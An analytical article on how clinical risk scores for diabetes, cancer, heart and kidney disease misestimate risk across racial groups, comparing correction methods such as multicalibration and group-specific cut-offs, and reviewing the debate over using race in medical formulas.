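American clinics have no official limit on diabetes tests, but less obvious forms of rationing are common. A clinic may have time to call only some of its patients, or a lifestyle programme may have only 30 places. If staff use risk scores to decide whom to call first, errors in scores well above 1.5% matter too.

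### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The diabetes model assumes that finding a case is worth 70 tests for every patient. The decisions in the two examples depend heavily on this number. If it were 50, the Asian patient at 2% would lose nothing by missing the test. If it were above 77, the White patient at 1.3% would benefit from the test. The average gains depend on it less, because changing the number also changes which patients are near the threshold. Coots and colleagues tried a wide range of values and found little change in the benefit of including race.

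The conclusion could change more if the benefit of detection differs between groups. If finding diabetes were twice as beneficial for Black patients, for example because of their higher risk of dialysis, their screening threshold would be about 0.7%. Using that lower threshold would then matter more than using risk estimates specific to their group, though a clinic would still have to know a patient's race to apply it. The problem is clearer with breast cancer, which Black women in the United States get less often than White women but die of at a 40% higher rate. A model that predicts only who will get the disease can therefore miss much of the benefit of earlier detection for Black women.

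A 30-year-old has more years in which to develop complications than a 60-year-old, and probably more to gain from early treatment. In the three-disease study, the models with and without race correctly selected people of almost the same ages, so allowing for age would barely change the comparison. Coots and colleagues did not report such a check for diabetes, where the under-screened patients tend to be young because estimated risk rises with age. The model also does not include any benefit from finding prediabetes.

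It matters even more that the model counts people who already know they have diabetes. If the undiagnosed shares for ages 35 to 70 also apply to younger adults, the Asian patient's 2% risk includes only about a 0.55% risk of undiagnosed diabetes. If finding such a case is worth 70 tests, testing this patient is a net loss of 0.61. But by the earlier calculation, the guideline behind the 70 implies that finding an undiagnosed case is worth about 570 tests. With that number, the Asian patient loses 2.1 instead of 0.40 by missing the test, while the White patient's loss from a needless test hardly changes. The published gains for Asian patients may therefore be several times too low, if the guideline's threshold is right for White adults.

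Both analyses also rely on the race-aware estimates. In the three-disease study, Coots and colleagues treat these estimates as the truth, so including race can never appear harmful. The colorectal cancer study described earlier tested its models on patients left out of the fitting, and including race slightly lowered net benefit for White and Black patients. For diabetes, a modest error in the estimates would greatly change the value of a test. Coots and colleagues report a diabetes rate of 2% among Asian patients with an estimate of 1%, which makes a test worth 0.40. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report a rate of 1.6%, which makes it worth only 0.12.

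The averages combine many small savings with a few large losses. Of 1,000 Asian patients with a 2% risk who aren't tested because of their score, 980 don't have diabetes, and each saves the cost of a test. The other 20 each lose 69 times that amount, or $6,900 if a test costs $100. The net loss is equal to the cost of 400 tests, or 0.40 tests per person. Someone who thinks that a serious loss to one person matters more than small savings to many others should want a lower threshold for everyone, which would also reduce the number of Asian patients who miss a test.

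Small losses can also add up over a lifetime, because doctors use many risk scores on the same patient. For example, a Black smoker whose risks of heart disease and lung cancer are both underestimated could miss both a statin and a lung scan. Coots and colleagues calculated the gains for each disease separately and did not estimate how often the same people lose out on care for more than one disease.

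## Tests of ways to correct the scores

Adding race as an input removes much of the miscalibration, but it requires refitting the score, and some health systems don't want race in the formula. Other corrections adjust the estimates afterwards, change the cut-off, use inputs that could stand in for race, or do without a score. Most of the tests so far concern heart disease and lung cancer, not diabetes.

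### Recalibrating each group

The simplest correction keeps the published score and adjusts its output. For each group g, a researcher fits two numbers to recent records:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a_g + b_g \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the original estimate and p′ the corrected one. The number a raises or lowers all of the group's estimates, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. In the colorectal cancer study, for example, estimates for Black patients were too close together, with a calibration slope of 1.51, so a value of b near 1.5 would have corrected their spread.

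Fitting two numbers takes much less data than building a new model. But as long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients within each group in the same order, so it can't make the score better at picking out the higher-risk people in a group. It also corrects only the group as a whole, so estimates for Asian patients could be right on average and still be too low for Asian women and too high for Asian men.

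### Multicalibration

Multicalibration extends the idea to many overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a score multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a tolerance α, in every group on a chosen list. The list can include any group that a computer can identify from the patient's data, such as "women under 50 with a high BMI". A score may still be wrong for a fraction α of each group. Their algorithm works as follows:

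1. Choose the groups, the tolerance and the width of the bands into which estimates will be sorted. Give everyone a starting estimate of 50%, or start from an existing score.
2. Take one group and one band, such as Asian patients with estimates between 1% and 2%. Skip it if it contains too small a share of the group.
3. Compare the average estimate of these patients with their observed rate of disease.
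4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance allows, move all of these patients' estimates by the difference.
5. Go through all groups and bands again until nothing needs changing, then give everyone in a band the band's average estimate.

Correcting one group can upset another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it does by adding up the squared distances between everyone's estimate and true risk. If x is the list of estimates before a correction, x′ the list after it, p* the true risks and |S| the number of patients corrected, then

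$$\lVert p^*-x\rVert^2 - \lVert p^*-x'\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2}{16}\,|S|.$$

The total starts at no more than 1 per person and can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

By the same argument, multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, because every correction moves the estimates closer to the truth overall. The average squared error is guaranteed to end up less than 6α above that of the starting score, where α is the tolerance. This guarantee is weak for a rare disease, because a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points still allows an added error of about 11 points for a typical patient.

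The choice of groups matters. In this invented example, four categories contain equal numbers of people, all with an estimated risk of 2%. The only groups listed are Asian patients, White patients, men and women.

| True risk | Asian men | Asian women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Case 2 | 3% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

In case 1, the algorithm raises the estimates of Asian patients to 2.5% and lowers those of White patients to 1.5%. It then checks men with an estimate of 2.5%, all of whom are Asian, and raises their estimates to 3%. It corrects the other three combinations of race and sex in the same way, although nobody listed "Asian men" as a group. In case 2, each of the four listed groups has a true rate of exactly 2%, so the checks find no error, even though every patient's estimate is wrong by one percentage point. The algorithm can find this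 error only if someone lists the combinations of race and sex as groups.

A model that is more accurate overall still needs such checks. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a simulated example in which flexible models such as random forests often have a smaller overall error than a simple linear model, but not necessarily smaller errors within groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that checking a score, by measuring how far it is from multicalibration, can take more computation than building a multicalibrated one. That result concerns enormous collections of groups, though, and a hospital with a few hundred groups can check them all.

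Multicalibration by race is still a race-aware method, because it uses a patient's group to choose the correction. Any errors in the outcome label, such as under-diagnosis, also carry over into the corrected scores.

### Multicalibration in a million patients

*Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) adapted the algorithm to two established tools. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, and FRAX estimates the risk of a bone fracture. The researchers used health records from Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, for 1,021,041 patients for the first tool and 1,116,324 for the second. They defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

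The heart disease and fracture tools were both well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of the groups. For heart disease, the estimates were off by about 20% or more in roughly two in five groups. After the correction, the estimates were within 7% of the recorded rate in three in five groups. Across all groups, the variance of the ratio of predicted to recorded cases fell by 98.8% for heart disease and 94.3% for fractures, so the typical deviation shrank by about 90% and 75%, respectively. The tools ranked patients as well as before.

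The test by Barda and colleagues is the best evidence that the method works on real patients, but the conditions were favourable. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that they fitted the corrections to 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, so the test patients came from the same population. Every group had at least 5,000 members. The main result is also about each group's average, whereas a screening decision depends on the estimates near the threshold.

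Some of the same researchers later tested multiaccuracy, a simpler version that makes the average estimate right in each group without checking separate risk bands. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) applied corrected models to patients from a different place and time, and to a population changed by migration. Averaged over the two experiments, the correction still reduced the mean calibration error by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%, but a clinic would need to check the model's calibration in its own patients.

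A clinic without its own outcome data could recalibrate a score to published rates. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, researchers used multicalibration to match a baseline model to reported death rates by age and sex. They had also planned to match the rates for people with particular illnesses, but didn't because they doubted the published figures. A clinic could match a diabetes score to national rates for each racial group in the same way, if the rates were for undiagnosed diabetes at each age.

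### Too few people in a group

Small groups limit every form of recalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their algorithm works with a number of patients proportional to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}},$$

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding more groups to the list therefore costs little, but small groups and tight tolerances are expensive. By this formula, a smallest group a quarter of the size requires 8 times as many patients, and halving the tolerance requires 45 times as many. These are numbers that suffice in the worst case, and real data may need fewer.

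The algorithm reuses the same records, and each check depends on earlier corrections, so it would eventually start correcting patterns that are due to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the information each check returns. If the current estimate is close enough to the observed rate, the check returns only that fact. Otherwise, it returns a close approximation of the observed rate.

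No such technique can make up for a lack of cases. Suppose a group of 5,000 people is spread evenly over ten bands. If the true diabetes rate in one band is 1.5%, the observed rate among its 500 people could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.6%. Estimating the rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 9,500 people in that band, more than half the size of the whole NHANES sample.

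Correcting a group's scores with too little data can do more harm than not correcting them. The harm from miscalibration grows with the square of the error, so a correction helps on average only if the group's true error is larger than the correction's standard error. If a score is 0.3 points too low for a group near the threshold, a correction based on 500 people would roughly triple the expected harm, while one based on 5,000 people would cut it to about a third.

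*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* gives a real example from northern Israel, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after a stroke, fitted to 487 patients without using population group. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, of whom 10 died. The two errors cancelled exactly, as the theory predicts for a model that omits group. But each group's interval includes perfect calibration, and the evidence that the groups differ is borderline (p = 0.048). Recalibrating would lower the estimates for Arab patients by about a third based on ten deaths, a number that could easily have been 7 or 13.

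Two compromises are to apply only part of the correction, or to fit a single shift for the whole group instead of one for each band. Researchers can also use the data to look for groups that need attention. Neher and Wolfson's method repeatedly splits patients by whichever characteristic best separates overestimated from underestimated risks, and stops when the differences could be due to chance. In their test on models of death after a heart attack, performance consistently differed by age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure. Neher and Wolfson warn that results for the smallest groups are unstable, and recommend checking whether a pattern remains when those groups are left out.

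### Different cut-offs for different groups

Moving the cut-off for one group has the same effect on a decision as shifting that group's estimates. Judging by the NHANES plots, a clinic using the race-unaware diabetes score could set the cut-off at an estimated risk of about 0.75% to 0.95% for Asian patients and a little above 2% for White patients. It would then test both groups at an actual risk of about 1.5% or higher. The estimates would still be wrong, which matters if a doctor tells patients their risk or uses the score for a decision with a different threshold.

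The best-known cut-offs of this kind use BMI. The American Diabetes Association uses a limit of 23 instead of 25 for younger Asian adults. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence counts people from Asian, Middle Eastern, Black African and African-Caribbean backgrounds as overweight from a BMI of 23 and obese from 27.5, instead of 25 and 30.

A doctor can apply such a rule without a computer, but it uses one number for very different groups. In the English study of 1.47 million people mentioned earlier, South Asian people developed diabetes as often at a BMI of 23.9 as White people did at 30. The equivalent BMI was 26.6 for Arab, 26.9 for Chinese and 28.1 for Black people. A shared cut-off of 27.5 is much too high for South Asian people and slightly too low for Black people. The English adjustment for Black people is also far smaller than Aggarwal's American figures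 suggest, so a cut-off from one country may not suit another.

### Cut-offs chosen for equal sensitivity

Group-specific cut-offs can also aim instead for the same sensitivity in each group, meaning that screening criteria would cover the same share of the people who later develop lung cancer. Blume and Aldrich pursued this goal in *Addressing algorithmic bias in lung cancer screening eligibility*, using the Southern Community Cohort Study, which is unusual among large American studies in having mostly Black participants. Of the 52,667 adults with a history of smoking, 65% were Black and 31% White, and 1,689 developed lung cancer over 15 years.

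One study compared two new sets of criteria, which use separate thresholds by race, with eight existing sets, including the Task Force's rule and versions of the PLCOm2012 model with and without race. Most of the existing criteria had lower sensitivity for Black participants (0.46 to 0.73) than for White participants (0.72 to 0.80). Removing race from the model did not close the gap, nor did using one risk threshold for everyone or dropping the limit on years since quitting smoking.

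Counting years of smoking instead of pack-years narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black and White participants, because Black smokers tend to smoke fewer cigarettes a day. But among participants who did not develop lung cancer, this rule selected 71% of Black and 61% of White participants. With race-specific thresholds, sensitivity was 0.71 to 0.73 for Black and 0.72 to 0.74 for White participants, and about half of the people without cancer in each group were selected.

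Setting a separate threshold for each group can make their sensitivities equal, so the more informative result is that this did not require scanning far more healthy Black smokers than healthy White ones. *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)* describes a similar approach, using data from a large American cancer screening trial. In the test data, a model with thresholds chosen for fairness between groups had a sensitivity of 85%, compared with 78% for the Task Force's rule, and was no worse at excluding people without cancer. It ranked people by risk about as well as PLCOm2012.

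Applying the same risk-model threshold to everyone can also narrow the gap in eligibility. In *Risk Model-Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, the ratio of people eligible under the Task Force's rule to people who develop lung cancer was 53% lower for African Americans than for White Americans. Selecting people by estimated risk reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

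Equal sensitivity and calibration can require different cut-offs, even when both favour the same group. Several lung cancer models underestimate risk for Black smokers, so lowering the cut-off for Black smokers brings the criteria closer to both goals, up to a point. If it were lowered further, Black smokers would qualify at a lower actual risk than White smokers. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups in Lung Cancer* shows that even if eligibility were based on the expected benefit of a scan instead of the risk of cancer, equal sensitivity would still require treating people with the same expected benefit differently.

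In diabetes screening, correcting the race-unaware score means testing more Asian patients and fewer White patients, but equal sensitivity would require a higher threshold for Asian patients than for White patients. The uncorrected score already has the effect of setting a higher threshold for Asian patients, so a clinic that aimed for equal sensitivity might see little reason to correct it.

### Replacing race with clinical and social inputs

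If race stands in for living conditions and health, a score that measures these directly might not need race. The American Heart Association took this approach in 2023 with its PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure. PREVENT replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which used race. The basic version uses age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes, kidney function, medication and, for heart failure, BMI. Doctors can add HbA1c, a urine test and a deprivation index for the patient's zip code. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that the equations come from data on 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian.

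PREVENT performed well in its first large tests. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) used records of more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. Among the 298,276 patients whose records allowed a comparison of the two tools, the old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group. PREVENT was better calibrated in all of them, including the Asian and Hispanic subgroups, with calibration slopes closer to 1. PREVENT leaves out race and the old equations include it, but the two tools also come from different periods and differ in their other inputs, so this result doesn't show that leaving race out helped.

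Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, found larger differences. They followed 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California for up to ten years from 2009. The table gives expected-to-observed ratios for the basic version of PREVENT. The last column shows the actual risk for people with an estimated risk of 7.5%, assuming the ratio is the same at every risk level.

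| Group | Expected-to-observed ratio | Actual risk at an estimate of 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 8.9% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.86 | 8.7% |
| Filipino | 1.06 | 7.1% |
| Asian, all groups | 1.18 | 6.4% |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 5.8% |
| Korean | 1.39 | 5.4% |

Au and colleagues describe calibration as good overall, but at the same estimated risk, White patients' actual risk was about 1.4 times that of Asian patients and 1.65 times that of Korean patients. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers counted everyone with missing smoking status, about 30% of people, as non-smokers. Smoking was more common among White patients, so this probably underestimated their risk more. The study didn't include Black or Hispanic patients.

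The deprivation index seems unlikely to close these gaps. Among the Kaiser members, 24% of Korean and 22% of Chinese adults lived in the least deprived tenth of areas, compared with 16% of White adults. Adding the index should therefore lower Korean and Chinese estimates relative to White ones, which is the right direction. But 5.6% of Asian adults as a whole lived in the most deprived tenth, compared with 3.1% of White adults, so the index would tend to raise Asian estimates that are already too high. The British QRISK heart disease scores include both ethnicity and deprivation, according to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*.

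Adding inputs to a score also means more patients will have missing data. Most of the Kaiser members had no recent HbA1c or urine result. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 52% of patients in a large validation study at Duke University's health system lacked even the cholesterol results that PREVENT requires. If patients with poor access to care are more likely to lack test results, a score that needs those results will exclude some of the people it is meant to help.

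Some tools have dropped race, or could. ReachMD's *Evaluating the Impact of a Race-Neutral US FRAX Model* (2025) reports on a version of the American FRAX without its race factors. Net eligibility for osteoporosis treatment changed by less than 5%, rising for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients and falling slightly for White patients. Whether these decisions are better depends on how many fractures each group has, which the change in eligibility doesn't measure.

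### Neighbourhood data for breast cancer

*Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators*, the All of Us study introduced earlier, compares race and ethnicity with neighbourhood data as predictors of breast cancer. The researchers matched 11,617 women with breast cancer to 34,810 women without it and built three models from age, earlier biopsies and family history. One model also included race and ethnicity, another included neighbourhood data, and the third included both. The neighbourhood data were a deprivation index for the zip code and survey answers about trust among neighbours, disorder, and the area's suitability for walking and exercise.

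When neighbourhood data replaced race, the share of cancers found among the fifth of women with the highest risk estimates changed by less than four percentage points. The researchers conclude that neighbourhood data may be able to replace race. However, none of the models separated women with and without cancer well (discrimination was 0.54 to 0.62), and two weak models can easily give similar results.

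Race and ethnicity accounted for 12% of the variation in the deprivation index and at most 4% of the variation in any of the survey scales, so the neighbourhood measures don't work by revealing a woman's race. If they improve calibration within groups, it must be because they capture some of the causes of the difference in risk.

The calibration results are mixed. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* measures calibration error as the average distance between observed and expected cases on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.10 means a difference of about 10%. The table shows results for two of the study's six sets of women.

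| Women | Group | With race | With neighbourhood data instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed after joining the study | Black | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| | Hispanic | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| | White | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Diagnosis known only from a survey | Black | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| | Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| | White | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Replacing race made calibration worse for Black women and better for Hispanic women among those diagnosed after joining. In three of the four sets of women diagnosed before joining, it improved calibration for Black women too. Chance could explain much of this, because the researchers tested the models on a fifth of the data. That leaves about 80 Black women with cancer in the first set, or eight in each tenth of estimated risk. With so few cases, even a perfect model would show errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

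Two thirds of the women hadn't answered the neighbourhood questions, so the researchers estimated their answers statistically. For women diagnosed before joining, the answers describe where they lived after diagnosis, which may not be where they lived when the cancer developed. There were too few Asian women to report on.

For diabetes, the social factors and body measurements that Coots and colleagues tried did not remove the miscalibration.

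### A rule that never takes away a scan

*Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* (Landy, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compares removing race from a model with using it only in a patient's favour. The model predicts how many days of life a person would gain from three yearly lung scans. One part estimates the risk of dying of lung cancer, and the other estimates life expectancy. People qualify for screening if their predicted gain is at least 16.2 days.

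Race affects the result for African Americans in two opposite ways. Their risk of dying of lung cancer is 1.48 times that of White people with the same smoking history and other risk factors, which makes a scan more valuable. But their overall death rate is 1.22 times as high, so someone saved from lung cancer gains fewer years of life. Both risks are lower for Hispanic and Asian Americans than for White Americans.

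When the researchers refitted both parts of the model without race, the other coefficients hardly changed, so smoking, education and illness did not compensate for its removal. The new model predicted only 72% of the lung cancer deaths recorded among African Americans (95% interval 52% to 100%). Applied to a national survey from 2015 to 2018, it reduced the number of eligible African Americans by 39% and increased the number of eligible Hispanic Americans by 108% and Asian Americans by 73%.

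By the original model's estimates, this shift under-screens one group and over-screens two others. Its size is uncertain for Hispanic Americans because the interval for their relative risk of lung cancer death runs from 0.40 to 1.19. If their true risk is close to that of White Americans, many of the newly eligible people would benefit from a scan.

The alternative rule keeps race in the model but calculates life expectancy twice for each minority patient, once as usual and once as if the patient were White, and uses the higher figure. Landy and colleagues reason that if a group's life expectancy is shorter because of discrimination or poor access to care, it is unfair to count this against a patient who needs a scan. The rule raised the number of eligible African Americans by 13%, and nobody lost eligibility.

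This works because the rule adjusts only life expectancy and keeps African Americans' higher lung cancer risk. But it deliberately departs from the most accurate estimate. Under the full model, everyone it adds has an expected gain of less than 16.2 days, so by that standard they are over-screened. Landy and colleagues warn against simply lowering thresholds for minority groups, because people who gain little from a scan still face its harms. Their rule limits this problem by adding only people whom the model would have included had they been White with the same lung cancer risk. Whether that justifies the extra scans is a judgment about fairness that can't be settled with calibration data.

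### Testing everyone in an age range

A clinic could also stop using a score and test everyone in a given age range. This needs no information about race, and nobody in the range can miss a test because of a wrong estimate, but it leads to more needless tests.

Coots and colleagues assume that finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 tests. The race-aware score leaves about 15% of adults aged 18 to 70 untested. If their average risk is 1%, testing one of them gives an average benefit worth 0.7 tests, for a net loss of 0.3 tests. Testing all of them would therefore lose 0.045 tests per adult in the whole population, three times the 0.015 lost by using the race-unaware score.

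Asian patients would be better off than with the race-unaware score, but White patients would be worse off, on the same assumption about average risk. White patients would lose the equivalent of 0.072 tests each instead of 0.016, because more of them have a risk below the threshold. This loss is small, about $7 per person if a test costs $100. If finding a case were worth 100 tests instead of 70, testing people with an average risk of 1% would break even.

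A narrower age range, such as the American Diabetes Association's 35 and over, brings back some of the original problem, because people of the same age have different risks in different groups. Age limits also leave gaps in breast cancer screening. The All of Us researchers note that about 4% of invasive breast cancers occur before age 40 and 20% after 74, outside the usual screening ages.

Screening everyone suits cheap, safe tests for common diseases. For lung cancer, Feng and colleagues' data covered people aged 50 to 80 with a history of smoking, and the Task Force's rule selected 38% of them. Scanning the whole group would take about 2.6 times as many scans, and most of the extra scans would be of people at low risk.

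### What each correction needs and which errors remain

| Correction | What it needs to know about the patient | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration for each group | Race or ethnicity and the score's usual inputs | Errors for smaller groups within each category, and chance errors where cases are few |
| Multicalibration | Every characteristic that defines a listed group, such as race, age, sex and income | Errors in groups that nobody listed or that are too small to check |
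| Separate cut-offs at the same actual risk | Race or ethnicity and the score's usual inputs | Wrong estimates, which affect any other decision based on them |
| Separate cut-offs for equal sensitivity | Race or ethnicity and the score's usual inputs | Different decisions for people with the same actual risk |
| Other inputs instead of race | Address, laboratory results or survey answers | Differences in risk that these inputs don't capture |
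| Landy and colleagues' rule | Race or ethnicity, smoking history and other illnesses | Some over-screening of African Americans, by the model's own estimates |
| Testing everyone in an age range | Age | Over-screening inside the range and under-screening outside it |

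## Guidelines, law and the dispute over using race

Most of the corrections just described work only if a clinic knows a patient's race or ethnicity and uses it in the decision. Since about 2020, American medicine has mostly moved the other way, removing race from formulas that used to include it. Supporters and critics of using race often have different formulas in mind, and an argument that is sound for one formula can fail for another.

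### The case for race as an input

The economist Charles Manski argued for race-aware scores in 2022, first alone and then with John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani. Coots and colleagues cite both papers for the view that leaving race out makes predictions less accurate and could widen health disparities. The argument rests on the premises that groups differ in risk even among people with the same recorded inputs, as they do for diabetes, and that a more accurate estimate leads to a better decision for the patient. Manski concludes that leaving race out harms patients of every race.

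The step from better estimates to better decisions has a short proof. Let V(p) be the expected value of a test to a patient with risk p, and count no test as zero. A doctor who knows only the inputs x has to make one decision for everybody who shares them. A doctor who also knows the group can decide for each group separately. With r(x, g) for the risk in group g, the best decisions are worth, on average,

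$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_g P(g\mid x)\,V(r(x,g))\Big)\ \text{ without race} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_g P(g\mid x)\,\max\big(0,\ V(r(x,g))\big)\ \text{ with it.}$$

Knowing a patient's race can't lower the value of the best testing decision, because the doctor can always ignore it. In the invented example from the theory section, 10,000 people had an estimated risk of 1.2%, but the true risk was 1.8% for the quarter who were Asian and 1.0% for the rest, who were White. If finding a case is worth 70 tests, the best decision that treats everyone the same is to test nobody, which has no net benefit. Testing only the Asian patients gives them an average net benefit worth 0.26 tests each and changes nothing for the White patients.

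The proof assumes that the doctor knows the true risk in each group, which requires enough data and a sound outcome label. It also assumes that testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested, and that asking about race does no harm in itself. Critics dispute all of these assumptions.

The empirical evidence for the argument is mixed. In the British data that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used, leaving ethnicity out reduced Asian participants' benefit from a diabetes programme by more than half. In the colorectal cancer study, including race did not clearly increase net benefit. Kerlikowske and colleagues want to keep race in their breast cancer score, but they don't claim that extra imaging becomes worthwhile at the score's cut-off for intermediate risk.

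### The case against

Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones made the best-known case against race adjustments in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. They listed race-adjusted formulas from many specialties and warned that many of them steered care away from Black and other minority patients. Coots and colleagues also cite Anirban Basu (2023) and Jessica Cerdeña, Marie Plaisime and Jennifer Tsai (2020) as critics of using race in clinical predictions.

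One objection to using race is that it is a poor stand-in for whatever causes the disease. *Diversity-in-a-dish* describes the worry that doctors who rely on average differences between races will pay less attention to more specific causes, such as poverty, pollution or particular gene variants. Cerdeña and colleagues instead propose "race-conscious medicine", which *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine* describes as treating racism, not race, as a key cause of illness. That paper gives the zip-code deprivation index in the PREVENT heart disease score as an example.

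Supporters of race-aware scores can reply that a good predictor doesn't have to be a cause. A zip code, for example, can help predict heart disease without causing it. *Ethnic diversity in precision medicine* argues that race and ethnicity are imprecise guides to genetics but remain relevant to the study of disease because they are associated with health behaviour, environment and access to care.

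The Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit organisation that helps hospitals remove race adjustments, responds that individual care should rest on the most relevant, evidence-based factors instead of broad racial categories. That is a good answer when patients' records contain such factors. For diabetes, they don't yet, because the extra inputs that Coots and colleagues tried did not close the gap. Until someone finds better inputs, a clinic must choose between a crude category and an estimate it knows is too low for Asian patients.

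Critics also fear that including race in a formula leads doctors to think of races as biological categories. *Medical educators' perceptions of race in clinical practice* reports a 2020 survey at Georgetown University in which 130 of 147 medical educators explained why race was important in clinical care. One gave as a reason that heart disease calculators use it, which hints at how formulas might have this effect. The reasoning is circular because it takes the formula as evidence for the assumption behind it.

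A race adjustment can also continue to mislead after it has been removed. *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, describes a study in which every chatbot tested wrongly stated that Black people normally have lower lung function than White people. KFF traces the mistake to older lung equations that adjusted for race. Neither finding shows that a diabetes score with a race term would change what doctors believe, but both make the worry reasonable.

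Using race in risk scores may also make patients lose trust. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, LaShyra Nolen, a doctor in Boston, describes a heart disease calculator that required an answer to "Black, White, or other?" at the end of a visit. Nolen had to ask or guess, usually with no time to explain why it mattered. Coots and colleagues concede that such a loss of trust could outweigh the small clinical gains from including race.

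A rough calculation from their figures shows that a small loss of trust could cancel the benefit of the race-aware score. In their model, a diabetes test for an adult at average risk is worth about 8 times its cost, and the race-aware score gains 0.015 times that cost per adult. If being asked about race led one adult in 540 to refuse such a test, the whole gain would disappear. For Asian patients, who gain 0.077 each, the gain would disappear if about one in 105 refused.

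Nobody knows whether the real loss is close to that, because both sides argue about patients' trust far more than they measure it. KFF reports that trust in AI tools for physical health advice is similar across racial and ethnic groups, but trusting a chatbot is different from trusting a score that asks for one's race. Leaving race out could also damage trust. An Asian patient who develops diabetes after a reassuring estimate may stop trusting a clinic that knew its score underestimated Asian patients' risk.

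### The kidney equation

Critics of race adjustments most often point to the equation for kidney function. Creatinine, a waste product of muscle, builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Laboratories enter a patient's creatinine, age and sex into an equation that gives an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. Until 2021, the equations also multiplied the result for Black patients, raising it by around 16% to 21%, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026).

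In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or below. The race adjustment raised a Black patient's result from 18 to 20.9 or 21.8, depending on the equation, so the patient didn't qualify until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17. For a patient losing three points a year, this meant qualifying about a year later than without the adjustment, and waiting time strongly affects who gets a kidney.

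The adjustment came from studies in which measured kidney function was better in Black participants than in White participants with the same creatinine level. Researchers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, an explanation that Nolen calls a racist assumption. The adjustment also applied the same multiplier to all Black patients, whatever their build. Kidney specialists disagreed about it for years before a task force voted to remove race from the equation, and laboratories phased out the old version in 2022. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national waiting list, then required transplant programmes to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equation had disadvantaged.

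A study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026 compared transplants before and after that correction began in 2023. Oza reports that the study covered more than 180,000 candidates, 56,000 of them Black. The correction affected 27% of the Black candidates and led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black candidates. If all the extra transplants went to people whose waiting time changed, that is about 20 more per 1,000 of those people.

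Candidates who weren't Black did not have lower odds of a transplant, but the data aren't strong enough to dismiss what an accompanying editorial called "faulty zero-sum concerns". Even if every extra kidney for a Black candidate had come from someone else, other candidates would have lost only about 2.4 transplants per 1,000, because they outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one. Rohan Khazanchi, one of the study's authors, also notes that the supply of kidneys may have grown in those years. A larger supply could hide a small loss to other candidates, and it would make it harder to tell how much of the gain among Black candidates came from the policy.

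The correction also helped some Black patients more than others. A candidate needed old laboratory results to show when the race-free figure would have reached 20. People with regular care had these results, but people who became very ill before seeing a doctor often didn't. Other research that Oza describes found that the size of the adjustment depended on where a candidate received care.

### Why a diabetes score is different

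The race term in the old kidney equation made Black patients look healthier and delayed their care. In a diabetes score, a race term raises the estimated risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, so more of them get tested. The objection that the kidney term withheld care from a minority group therefore doesn't apply to the diabetes term.

Transplants are also scarce, so a patient who just misses the cut-off for a kidney may lose far more than one who just misses the cut-off for a diabetes test.

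The kidney case also had a better substitute for race. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine does, so a doctor can use it to check an estimate that muscle might distort. A doctor could likewise settle a doubtful diabetes estimate with a blood test, but the score is supposed to limit who gets that test.

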